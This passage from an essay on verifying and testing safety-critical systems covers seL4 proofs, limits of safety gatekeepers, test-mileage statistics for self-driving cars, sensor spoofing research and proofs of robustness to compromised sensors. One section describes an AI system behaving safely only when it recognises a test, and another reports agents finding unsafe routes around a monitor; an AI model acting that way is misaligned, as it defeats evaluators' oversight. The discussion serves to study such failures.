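Supporters of provable safety reply that engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of having to verify arbitrary ones. They can keep the critical part small, limit what it can do and write the proof alongside the code. The strongest evidence for this is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs on a computer may do). In August 2026 the verification company Proofcraft (2026) completed a proof that seL4 on AArch64, a common type of processor, stops applications from learning information without authorisation. Proofcraft had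 already proved that the kernel behaves as specified and protects data from unauthorised changes. As long as the proof's published assumptions hold, an attacker who takes over an unimportant application therefore cannot use it to compromise a critical one.

According to Ammann, seL4 has also withstood sustained expert attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. The proof covers far more attacks than the attackers could try, but their failure is evidence that the proof's assumptions fit the real machine.

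This reply works well for infrastructure whose job engineers can define, but it is much less convincing for an AI system meant to do almost anything a person asks. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doubts that it can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Somebody will still want a general system for the tasks that ordinary software does badly. Anyone can also turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer.

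### Translating requirements into formulas

AI that can write a proof may still get the specification wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions, and identifies specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary English into a formal planning language, which describes the available actions, their effects and the goal. Such translations usually follow the rules of the language, but on this benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning.

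A translation can be valid and still be wrong. Suppose the requirement is "get approval before making a payment". The correct formula requires an earlier approval for every payment, but a mistaken translation might require a later payment for every approval. An agent that makes payments without ever asking for approval satisfies the mistaken formula, because there are no approvals that require a later payment. A prover could then correctly prove that the agent satisfies the formula, and the owner would wrongly conclude that no payment goes out without approval.

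The figures come from a single benchmark and may soon be out of date. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the nine main claims in their review the lowest rating for certainty. But even a much better translator would leave open whether a formula expresses what people meant. One way to find out is to show them examples, such as a payment without approval, and ask whether the rule should forbid each one. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines validation to include checking that the specification itself meets people's needs.

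A correctly translated rule can also be too weak. In one study described by Dantas and colleagues, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that handle transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The rules covered individual actions rather than the whole task, which was what the owners cared about.

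### Why no rulebook can certify every safe program

Some results from 2026 seem to show that safety proofs are impossible in general. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI that writes programs and a gatekeeper that reads each one before it runs. A program is safe if it never performs a certain forbidden operation. The gatekeeper may approve a program only on finite evidence that a computer can check. Pérez-Acle proves that no such gatekeeper can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

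A program could check each even number from 4 upwards and open the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, still unproved in November 2026, is that no such number exists. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so a gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture to certify the program.

Someone may eventually prove Goldbach's conjecture, so the full argument uses every possible computation. For any computation, one can write a program that runs it and opens the safe if it ever finishes. This program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever, so a perfect gatekeeper would eventually confirm that the computation runs forever whenever it does. If the computation finishes instead, running it will eventually show that. Doing both at once would tell us whether any given computation finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no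 procedure can do this.

If programs may run only for a limited time, the gatekeeper can answer the question by running each one in isolation for the full time and observing what it does. But Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper that is always right must spend roughly that long on some programs, however it analyzes the code.

Engineers can still prove that a particular system is safe. The theorem is about a gatekeeper that has to approve *every* safe program. A real gatekeeper can accept only programs that come with a proof, and refuse the Goldbach program even if it is harmless. In simulations of 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle finds that the difficulty is rare unless somebody constructs a program to cause it. Pérez-Acle also proves that no gatekeeper can certify every program that keeps a secret. Proofcraft could still prove confidentiality for seL4 because it had to deal with only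 one kernel, which its designers had built with proof in mind.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion than its theorem supports. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan proves that, for large n, a fixed proof system cannot prove both that a record of an AI's behaviour complies with a policy and that the record's complexity is above n. The paper concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a given complexity.

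But the obstacle is the claim about complexity, which the mathematician Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 to be unprovable. For example, a list of a million random distances, all greater than two metres, is almost certainly very complex, but a proof system may be unable to prove that it is. A computer can still easily prove that every distance exceeds two metres by checking each one.

### When an AI system can recognise a test

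Tests remain the main evidence for requirements that nobody can formalise. But an AI system, unlike brakes, might perform better in a test than in real use if it can tell the two apart.

If an AI system behaves safely only when it recognises a test, and it recognises every test, it will get the same results as a system that always behaves safely. Running more tests of the same kind will not tell the two apart. Dalrymple and colleagues give this as one reason for wanting proofs, since any empirical evaluation has to assume that the test inputs are sufficiently like those the system will meet in use. Testers would instead need tests that the system cannot recognise or evidence about how it works inside.

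## How much can testing establish?

A long run of tests without a failure is evidence that failures are rare, and a longer run supports a lower estimate of the failure rate. Testing can settle questions about fairly frequent failures, such as minor crashes, but it is almost useless for showing that a disaster will happen no more than once in a billion hours.

The arithmetic treats failures as random. A program that mishandles some combination of inputs will usually mishandle it every time, so the randomness lies in when that combination occurs. A failure rate therefore depends on both the system and the conditions in which people use it.

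### Counting failure-free miles

Suppose a self-driving car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. Testers who want to rule out a rate of p or worse with confidence C need n to be so large that a car with rate p would have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record:

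e⁻ᵖⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the distance they need:

n = −ln(1 − C)/p

To show with 95% confidence that failures happen less than once in a million miles, testers need about three million miles without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. The 95% means that a car that averages one failure per million miles would pass this test only one time in twenty. It does not mean that a car that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

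In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied this to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so showing that a self-driving car does no worse takes 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. If one person dies during the trial, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far cars must drive to measure their failure rate to within 20%, and to show that they are 20% better than human drivers:

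| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The failure rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

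For deaths, the test in the last row would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. If the cars were only 5% better than human drivers, the test would require 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators' guidance for airliners sets a much harder target, that a catastrophic failure should happen at most about once in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, demonstrating this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously, or 342 years for a thousand.

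Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered several ways to avoid measuring a tiny failure rate directly and rejected them. Engineers can fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement, but the last faults appear so rarely that observing the trend takes far too long. Engineers can also have separate teams write versions of a program that vote on the output. If the versions failed independently, their modest failure rates would multiply into a tiny one. But experiments had shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and measuring how often they do so takes about as much testing as measuring the tiny rate directly. Butler and Finelli concluded that software might still be reliable enough, but that testing could not quantify its reliability.

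In the same year Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using Bayesian reasoning, in which people start with a degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in. Suppose engineers begin with no idea of the failure rate and treat every rate as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another s hours is

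t/(t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Showing that a system has an even chance of surviving a billion hours would therefore take a billion hours of testing without a failure.

Engineers usually know something relevant before testing starts, such as that the same team's earlier products worked well or that the development process was careful. In the simplest version of the mathematics, this knowledge counts as b failure-free hours added to the t hours of actual testing. This helps a lot when the target is modest. But if the target calls for 3 billion hours and the tests last 10,000, prior belief has to supply nearly all of the 3 billion. The tests would then have almost no effect on the conclusion, and anyone who doubted the prior belief would have no reason to accept that conclusion.

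Belief that the software has no dangerous fault at all is more useful. Suppose engineers give this a probability of 90%, perhaps because of a proof, and know nothing about the failure rate in the other 10% of cases. After t hours of testing without a failure, the worst case is a rate of roughly one failure per t hours, because a much higher rate would probably have shown up in testing and a much lower one would hardly ever cause an accident. Even then, the chance of a failure in the next hour is only about 0.04/t.

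They need about 40 million clean hours to bring this chance down to one in a billion. They would have needed a billion hours if they had treated every rate as equally plausible. If they can justify 99% instead of 90%, about 4 million hours is enough, and a thousand aircraft could fly that in five months. But this lower figure depends on the 99% being justified, and more flying does little to show whether it is.

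### What Waymo's miles can resolve

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, nearly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. It drove most of these miles after release, while serving the public, so they do not contradict the claim that nobody could drive this far before release.

Waymo counts every crash that its cars are in, whoever was at fault. For comparison it uses police-reported crashes and mileage in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, it reports:

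- 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone (841 fewer)
- 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle (357 fewer)
- 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death (55 fewer)

The first figure depends partly on a correction for crashes never reported to the police. American safety officials estimate that these make up about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74%, which is still large.

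The third figure is based on very few events. A 95% reduction that amounts to 55 fewer crashes implies about three for Waymo against 58 for human drivers. If Waymo's long-run average over this distance were as high as nine, chance would produce three or fewer only about 2% of the time. Even nine would be a reduction of about 85%. So if the comparison is fair, the cars do have far fewer serious crashes than the average driver in these places.

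Waymo includes deaths among serious crashes but does not report them separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reports that human drivers on city streets were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, counting each vehicle separately (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance they have driven. If they had been in only two, we could not quite rule out luck, because drivers at the human rate would be in two or fewer about 6% of the time.

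The IIHS study is also the best independent check on Waymo's claims, although it covers only about 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024. Companies have to report even trivial bumps, which human drivers often don't report. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

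Some results became inconclusive when the crashes were split by type. Three of the 64 crashes involved cyclists, which put Waymo's rate 19% above the human rate, but the confidence interval ran from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times as high. Waymo's later data are much more conclusive, with nine injury crashes involving cyclists where human drivers would have had 65.

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements about what people would report are subjective, and that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, which lowers the number of injuries. Human averages include drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can do better than average without being safe. The results apply to Waymo's cars in the cities studied and provide little evidence about other companies' cars. IIHS president David Harkey called Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo’s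 driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

A much less favourable report, from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans, puts Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes replies that a single incident makes up a third of the statistical case, which suggests that the rate is based on three crashes. If so, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4 because of chance alone. The comparison group matters too, as professional drivers may well be safer than the average motorist.

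The formula also assumes that the system stays the same, but Waymo changes its software and mostly pools the results from every version. Pooling is reasonable for judging the company's record so far, but it gives weaker evidence about a newly released version, which might have a new fault.

Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, thinks that Waymo's claims are overstated and that it will be years before anyone knows the overall effect at scale. Koopman also distinguishes statistical gains from specific unsafe behaviour, and Waymo's record with school buses illustrates the difference. In November 2026 the American road-safety regulator opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles after the company's taxis drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo had already released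 a software fix, but most of the reported incidents happened after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query...*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so a table of crashes would include none of these incidents, even though few people would call a driver who repeatedly did this careful.

### What simulation adds

Most test miles are uneventful, and simulation lets engineers skip them. Suppose a child runs in front of the car once in a million miles, and the car fails to stop one time in a thousand. This causes one accident in a billion miles. To rule out a rate that high on the road, testers would need to drive 3 billion miles without such an accident. In a simulator, they would only need to simulate the child running out 3,000 times, with the car stopping every time.

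Simulation reduces the testing needed by splitting the accident rate into two larger numbers: how often a child runs out, and how often the car fails when one does. The simulator estimates only how often the car fails. How often children run out has to be measured in the real world, and if it is ten times as often as the engineers think, the accident rate is ten times their estimate. The simulated child must also look and move enough like a real one to the car's cameras for the software to react in the same way.

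Before its cars had driven many miles, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence about situations that kill people today, but crashes between human drivers don't include mistakes that only a computer would make. Engineers can simulate such a mistake only if somebody thinks of it or the simulator happens to generate it.

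### Using a proof to reduce the testing

Testing becomes much more manageable when a system has a second line of defence, such as a simple backup that can keep the system safe if the complicated main channel fails. If each channel failed once in a thousand demands (occasions when it has to act), and their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million demands.

Multiplying the two channels' failure rates gives the wrong result if the same demands are hard for both. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of the hard ones and never on the others. Each channel still fails once in 1,000 demands overall. But both fail on one in a hundred of the hard demands, so the pair fails once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as the multiplied rates would predict.

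The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way to multiply safely. Their method asks for the probability that the backup is *imperfect*, meaning that it would ever fail, on any demand. The pair can fail only if the main channel fails on this demand and the backup is imperfect. Whether the backup is perfect was settled when engineers built it, so it does not depend on which demand turns up. For given values of the two probabilities, the events are therefore independent:

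P(both fail) ≤ P(main channel fails) × P(backup is imperfect)

Rushby, in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (2009), gives an example in which the main channel is 0.999 reliable and the backup has a 0.999 probability of perfection, so together they are at least 0.999999 reliable. Testers can establish the main channel's reliability at 95% confidence with about 3,000 failure-free demands. Testing the whole system to one failure in a million would take 3 million, but the proof of the backup makes those additional tests unnecessary.

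A proof alone doesn't give a probability of 0.999, because the specification or the model could be wrong. Rushby interprets this number to mean that, of 1,000 systems engineered in a similar way, only one would ever fail. Hardly anyone has 1,000 comparable systems, so experts have to estimate the probability. Their doubts about the two channels may also be connected. If both teams worked from the same mistaken account of the hazards, the main channel may be worse than it seems and the backup more likely to be imperfect. Multiplying the best estimates for the two channels would then give too optimistic an answer.

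The method suits requirements that nobody can fully formalise, because only the backup needs a formal specification. Engineers could test how well a car recognises pedestrians and prove that, at low speed, a simple emergency brake stops the car for any solid object. The bound would cover the collisions that the brake is meant to prevent, and other requirements would still need their own tests.

A backup can also cause accidents by stepping in when nothing is wrong. Rushby describes a 1997 American Airlines flight that was rolling at more than 40 degrees a second during a violent upset. The aircraft's monitoring equipment treated that roll rate as implausible and triggered a reset, so the pilots lost their instruments while they were trying to recover. Rushby says that when a monitor can switch the system into another mode, the monitor's own perfection matters most.

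### When somebody chooses the conditions

Rushby's paper also analyses a pair of computers that carry out the same calculation while a checker compares their answers. An automated tool searched for ways the pair could give a wrong answer without raising an alarm, and Rushby added assumptions until the tool found no more. One assumption was that when both computers receive the same input, that input is correct. If one faulty sensor feeds both computers, they will agree on a wrong answer.

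An attacker can make that happen deliberately. In the last example, the main channel's figure of one failure in a thousand came from ordinary demands with working sensors. An attacker who controls a sensor might find a reading that makes the main channel fail every time, which would raise the bound on joint failure from one in a million to one in a thousand. If the proof of the backup also assumed that the sensor was accurate, there would be no bound on joint failure.

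Suppose the braking car is travelling at 20 m/s while its speed sensor reports 5 m/s. With the same figures as before, a controller that relies on the sensor will let the car accelerate until the obstacle is about 3.2 metres away, even though the car needs at least 40 metres to stop.

Test drivers could cover 275 million miles with a working speed sensor and never encounter a false speed reading. Their results would still be a good estimate of how often the car crashes in the conditions they sampled. But the attacker can cause the false reading on every trip, so its rarity in the tests offers no protection. Whether we can learn anything about the attacked car from the tests depends on what the false reading can affect.

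## What does it mean that a compromised sensor cannot affect a property?

A compromised sensor is one whose reading an attacker or a fault can set to any value. It cannot affect a property if the false reading allows no behavior relevant to that property that the true reading would not also allow. Engineers can define this precisely by comparing the system with true readings to the system with false ones, even when nobody can write the property down.

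### What false readings have done

Researchers have falsified the readings of many kinds of sensor without touching the software that uses them. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, attacked lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. In a simulator, a false obstacle made a car running Baidu's Apollo software brake from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second. Another kept a car waiting at a traffic light after it turned green. They did not show that the attack would work on a real road.

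Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested attacks in conditions much closer to real driving. They hid real objects from the lidar of a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h, and succeeded at least 96% of the time until only the braking distance of 20 metres remained. In a separate experiment, a car controlled by real driving software failed to detect an SUV-sized object in front of it.

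In 2013, the crew of a 213-foot yacht in the Mediterranean invited University of Texas researchers aboard, and the researchers fed the yacht false GPS signals. Whenever the navigation system showed that the yacht had drifted, the crew corrected the course, and each correction took it off course. According to UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013), the yacht ended up hundreds of metres from its intended track. No alarm sounded, and the chart display showed a straight line throughout.

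Sound can crash a drone by disturbing the gyroscopes that sense its rotation, as Son, Shin and colleagues showed in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015). Other researchers have used magnetic fields to falsify the wheel speeds that a car's anti-lock brakes rely on.

A false reading does harm only if it changes what the system does. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on self-driving vehicles, traces the steps from each attack to its consequences. In one case, false lidar signals make the software miss an object, so it plans a bad path and the car crashes. This happens only if the software gives the lidar more weight than the other sensors, because if another sensor overrules the lidar, the software still detects the object.

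### An attack as a change to one line

Xiang and colleagues model only the result of falsifying a sensor, not how an attacker does it. They first split the braking car's velocity v into two variables, the physical velocity vₚ and the sensed velocity vₛ, and likewise split the distance to the obstacle into dₚ and dₛ.

Each control cycle now begins by reading the sensors:

`vₛ := vₚ ; dₛ := dₚ`

The controller then uses only vₛ and dₛ to decide whether the car may accelerate. The differential equations change only vₚ and dₚ, and the safety property is dₚ > 0. As long as the sensors work, this car behaves exactly like the original one.

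To compromise the speed sensor, Xiang and colleagues replace its assignment:

`vₛ := * ; dₛ := dₚ`

The star stands for any real number, and the program picks a new one in every cycle. Modeling an attack on several sensors means replacing the assignment for each one.

A claim about a hybrid program has to hold for every run, and therefore for every possible sequence of false readings. Those sequences include the ones produced by an attacker who knows everything about the car and always picks the worst number, by a sensor stuck at zero, or by a sensor with a loose wire.

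Real attackers usually cannot make a sensor report any reading they choose. Cao and colleagues could reliably add about 60 false points to a lidar scan, while a real vehicle can show up as a thousand. A proof that holds for any reading also covers these weaker attackers, but such a proof may be impossible only because of readings that no attacker could produce. *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies attackers who can shift a reading only by a limited amount.

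The model does restrict the attacker in other ways. A sensor attack cannot rewrite the controller, cut a brake line or make the control cycle longer. It can affect the car's motion only by misleading the controller.

The attack also leaves every original run possible, because the star may assign the true value. It may add other runs, and it matters only if one of them violates the safety property.

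### Robust safety is a conditional

Xiang and colleagues call a system robustly safe against an attack on certain sensors if the following holds:

*If* the uncompromised system is safe, *then* the system with those sensors compromised is safe too.

"Safe" has the same meaning as before: whenever the precondition holds at the start, the postcondition holds after every possible run.

The braking car is not robustly safe against an attack on its only speed sensor. The earlier proof showed that the uncompromised car is safe, but if the sensor reports 5 m/s when the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the car can accelerate until it is too close to the obstacle to stop.

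Three speed sensors would solve this problem if the controller used the reading that at least two of them shared. If an attacker compromised any one sensor, the other two would still agree on the true speed, so vₛ would always equal vₚ. The car would therefore be robustly safe against an attacker who controls at most one sensor.

A system can be robustly safe without being safe. For example, a car with no brakes and a controller that always accelerates will hit the obstacle whatever its sensors report. Because the car is unsafe even when uncompromised, the "if" part of the definition is false and the conditional as a whole is true. The car therefore counts as robustly safe against every sensor attack.

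The compromised system can do everything the uncompromised one can, so if the uncompromised system is unsafe, the compromised one is too. Robust safety therefore means that the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, but it does not establish which.

This allows engineers to divide the work. One team can study what a false reading affects while another studies whether the system is safe when its sensors work. The second team might use a proof or tests, although tests cannot show that every run is safe. Xiang and colleagues point out that the first team may succeed even when proving safety is beyond current tools.

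### Matching the runs of two systems

Xiang and colleagues compare the two systems' runs to prove robust safety. One of their examples adds a cabin thermometer to the braking car. The car warms the cabin when the thermometer reads below a target temperature and cools it when the thermometer reads above the target.

Suppose the car is 60 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s and starts to brake at 5 m/s², with ten control cycles a second. The cabin is at its target of 20°C with the heating off. We can compare a run in which the thermometer works with one in which an attacker makes it read −40°C:

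| | Speed in both runs | Distance in both runs | Cabin, true reading | Cabin, false reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 m/s | 60 m | 20°C | 20°C |
| After one cycle | 19.5 m/s | 58.025 m | 20°C | 20.1°C |
| After two cycles | 19 m/s | 56.1 m | 20°C | 20.2°C |

The cabin temperatures differ, but the speeds and distances match after every cycle. If every run of either car can be matched in this way with a run of the other, the cars are equivalent with respect to speed and distance.

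The general definition uses a set H of variables. Let α be one control cycle of the first system, including the motion that follows, and let β be one cycle of the second. The systems are *H-equivalent* if, for every run of α that passes through the states ω₀, ω₁, …, ωₙ, some run of β passes through states ν₀, ν₁, …, νₙ such that

ωₖ(x) = νₖ(x) for every variable x in H and every k from 0 to n

and the same holds with α and β exchanged. Here ω₀ is the starting state, ωₖ is the state after k cycles, and ωₖ(x) is the value of x in that state. Both runs have the same number of cycles, which is reasonable because the attack cannot change how often the controller acts.

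With H = {vₚ, dₚ}, the car with the compromised thermometer is equivalent to the uncompromised car. If we add the cabin temperature to H, the equivalence fails. In the second cycle, the false reading makes the car heat a cabin that is already above its target, which a car with a working thermometer never does.

The matching run only has to be possible, and it may be very unusual. Suppose a fault could only make the speed sensor read too high. The car might then brake to a standstill far from the obstacle. The model lets the controller brake at any time, so the uncompromised car could do the same, and the two cars are equivalent with respect to speed and distance. But test drivers might never have seen the uncompromised car do this, which matters if the evidence for its safety comes from tests.

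### Why nobody has to write the property down

Xiang and colleagues' first theorem is that a system is robustly safe against an attack if its compromised and uncompromised versions are H-equivalent, where H contains every variable that appears in the precondition or postcondition.

For the proof, assume the uncompromised system is safe, and take any run of the compromised system that starts with the precondition true. By equivalence, the uncompromised system has a run with the same values of the variables in H at the start and after every cycle. The precondition depends only on those variables, so it is also true at the start of this second run. Since the uncompromised system is safe, the postcondition is true when the second run ends. The first run ends with the same values of the variables in H, so the postcondition is true there too.

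The argument requires only that the postcondition depend on nothing outside H. It doesn't otherwise use the postcondition's content, so it would work equally well for dₚ > 0, for dₚ > 5 or for a condition a thousand pages long.

This is why the method can handle requirements that nobody can formalise. Suppose passengers must never be "alarmingly close to the obstacle for the speed of the car". Nobody can say exactly what counts as alarming, but if it depends only on speed and distance, passengers would judge any two moments with the same speed and distance the same way. Every combination of speed and distance that the car reaches with a false thermometer reading is one the uncompromised car could also reach. So if the uncompromised car never alarms its passengers, the car with the compromised thermometer never does either.

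A formula shows which variables a requirement depends on. Without one, engineers have to work out the variables themselves, and they may get them wrong. For example, if passengers are more easily alarmed in an overheated cabin, a requirement not to alarm them depends on temperature as well as speed and distance, so a compromised thermometer could affect whether it is met.

Engineers can reduce this risk by listing more variables than they think they need, because equivalence for a long list implies equivalence for any part of it. For the thermometer, they could list every variable in the model except those that describe the cabin's heating. They would then only have to justify the claim that the requirement does not depend on the heating, which is much easier than defining the requirement.

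The same reasoning applies to "the car recognises pedestrians". Whether the car meets this requirement depends on what is in the street, what the camera records and what the software reports. The model can leave all three unspecified, as long as the heating system cannot change them. Engineers could then prove that the thermometer has no effect on pedestrian recognition without defining "pedestrian" or knowing how well the software recognises one.

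Xiang and colleagues write that even when a system needs empirical validation because nobody can state its correctness formally, engineers can often prove that its safety property does not depend on the compromised sensors. Their theorem is about formulas, but its proof also works for unwritten conditions, as we have just seen. They have less support for saying "often", because only one of their three case studies, on the Boeing 737 MAX, leaves the safety property unstated.

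Equivalence also covers requirements about a whole journey, because it matches the two runs after every cycle and not only at the end. For example, whether a ride is jerky depends on how speed and acceleration change over time, so the list has to include both, along with the clock t, which records how long each cycle lasted. Every journey in the compromised car then has the same record of speeds, accelerations and times as some possible journey in the uncompromised car. So if no journey in the uncompromised car is jerky, none in the compromised car is either.

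This holds only for what is in the record. Equivalence compares the systems only at the end of each cycle, so in principle it could miss a jolt that begins and ends within one cycle. At ten cycles a second, such a jolt would last less than a tenth of a second.

### When equivalence is too strict

The theorem does not work in reverse. A system can be robustly safe even though the compromised and uncompromised versions are not equivalent. Xiang and colleagues show this with a program that repeats two assignments:

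`(b := 1 ; a := b)*`

The postcondition is b > 0, and the attacker controls a. Suppose the precondition is that a and b are both positive. The uncompromised program is safe, because b starts positive and is 1 after every cycle. An attack replaces the second assignment with `a := *`, which has no effect on b, so the compromised program is safe too. The program is therefore robustly safe.

But the precondition includes a, so the theorem requires the two versions to agree on a as well as b. The compromised program can finish its first cycle with a = 7, while the uncompromised program always finishes it with a = 1, so the two versions are not equivalent.

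(The paper's own precondition is only a > 0. This allows b to start at −1, and the program may stop before its first cycle, leaving b negative. The uncompromised program is then unsafe, and it is robustly safe only in the way that the car without brakes is.)

The theorem assumes more than its proof uses. The proof only requires the two runs to agree on the precondition's variables at the start and on the postcondition's variables at the end. In this program, the value of a matters only at the start, before the attacker can change it. The sensor may therefore be harmless even if engineers cannot prove equivalence, so they should check whether the variable that differs matters to the requirement.

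### Keeping the thermometer away from the speed

Sometimes engineers want to protect a quantity whatever the safety requirements turn out to be. For example, nobody should be able to change a car's speed by tampering with its cabin thermometer, even if the change would not cause a crash. In security, *integrity* means freedom from improper influence. The car's speed is a high-integrity variable because a compromised sensor must not influence it. The thermometer reading is a low-integrity variable because an attacker may control it.

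Xiang and colleagues call their second property *robustness of high-integrity state*. A system has it if its compromised and uncompromised versions are H-equivalent, where H is the set of high-integrity variables. They used KeYmaera X to prove this for the thermometer and the car's speed.

Unlike robust safety, this property is not a conditional statement. It describes what the thermometer can influence, so it can hold whether or not the car is safe. It is also more general, because one proof covers every requirement that depends only on the high-integrity variables, including requirements about speed that no one has thought of yet.

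The proof applies to a model in which the heating can change only the cabin's temperature. In an electric car, the heater and the motor share a battery, so an attacker who kept the heater running might drain it and eventually slow the car. A model that included the battery would need a new proof, and the attempt might fail.

### Noninterference and hyperproperties

Computer scientists studied this kind of independence long before they applied it to cars. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced *noninterference* for computers that several people share. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. If the first group handles secrets, noninterference means the second group cannot learn them through the computer.

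Secrecy requires that confidential inputs not influence outputs the public can see. The same idea can protect integrity by requiring that untrusted inputs not influence trusted outputs. Robustness of high-integrity state is very similar to this integrity requirement, with the thermometer reading as the untrusted input and the car's speed as the trusted output.

Unlike an ordinary safety property, noninterference can't be judged from a single run. If a car hits an obstacle, a recording of the journey proves that it violated d > 0. But if a recording shows a car slowing to 19 m/s while its thermometer reads −40°C, we can't tell from the recording whether the thermometer caused the car to slow down. We would also have to know what the car would have done with a different reading.

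Properties that compare runs or systems in this way are *relational*. In 2008 Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider gave the name *hyperproperties* to a broader class that includes noninterference. They treat an ordinary property as a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if each of its runs is in the set. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of a system's possible runs. "Every request gets an answer within a second" is an ordinary property, because one slow answer violates it. "The average answer takes less than a second" is a hyperproperty, because the average depends on all the runs and one slow answer isn't enough to show a violation.

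Testers can look for interference by driving the same route twice with different thermometer readings. If the speeds differed and everything else were identical, the thermometer reading would be the cause. In practice, a driver may brake slightly earlier the second time, so a difference in speed is only weak evidence of interference. If the speeds are the same, a thermometer reading the testers didn't try might still have changed them.

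A proof can cover every reading, but it has to compare two runs in which the driver makes the same choices. KeYmaera X does not directly support such comparisons, because the formula `[α]φ` describes what is true after each run of a single program.

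## How is that independence proved?

Xiang and colleagues prove H-equivalence in two ways. *Decomposition* compares the compromised and uncompromised systems part by part, and works well when a false reading affects only one small part. *Self-composition* joins the two systems into a single program, so that KeYmaera X can compare them with an ordinary proof. This takes more work but can handle a false reading whose effects spread through the system.

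### Comparing programs part by part

Decomposition uses five rules. Here "A ≈ B on H" means programs A and B are H-equivalent. A program *reads* a variable if it may use the value the variable had before the program started.

| Rule | Statement |
|---|---|
| Same program | A ≈ A on H |
| Shorter list | If A ≈ B on H′, and H is part of H′, then A ≈ B on H |
| Longer list | If A ≈ B on H, and neither program mentions any variable in H′, then A ≈ B on H ∪ H′ |
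| Sequence | If A ≈ B on H, C ≈ D on H, and H contains everything that C and D read, then (A ; C) ≈ (B ; D) on H |
| Loop | If A ≈ B on H, and H contains everything that A and B read, then A* ≈ B* on H |

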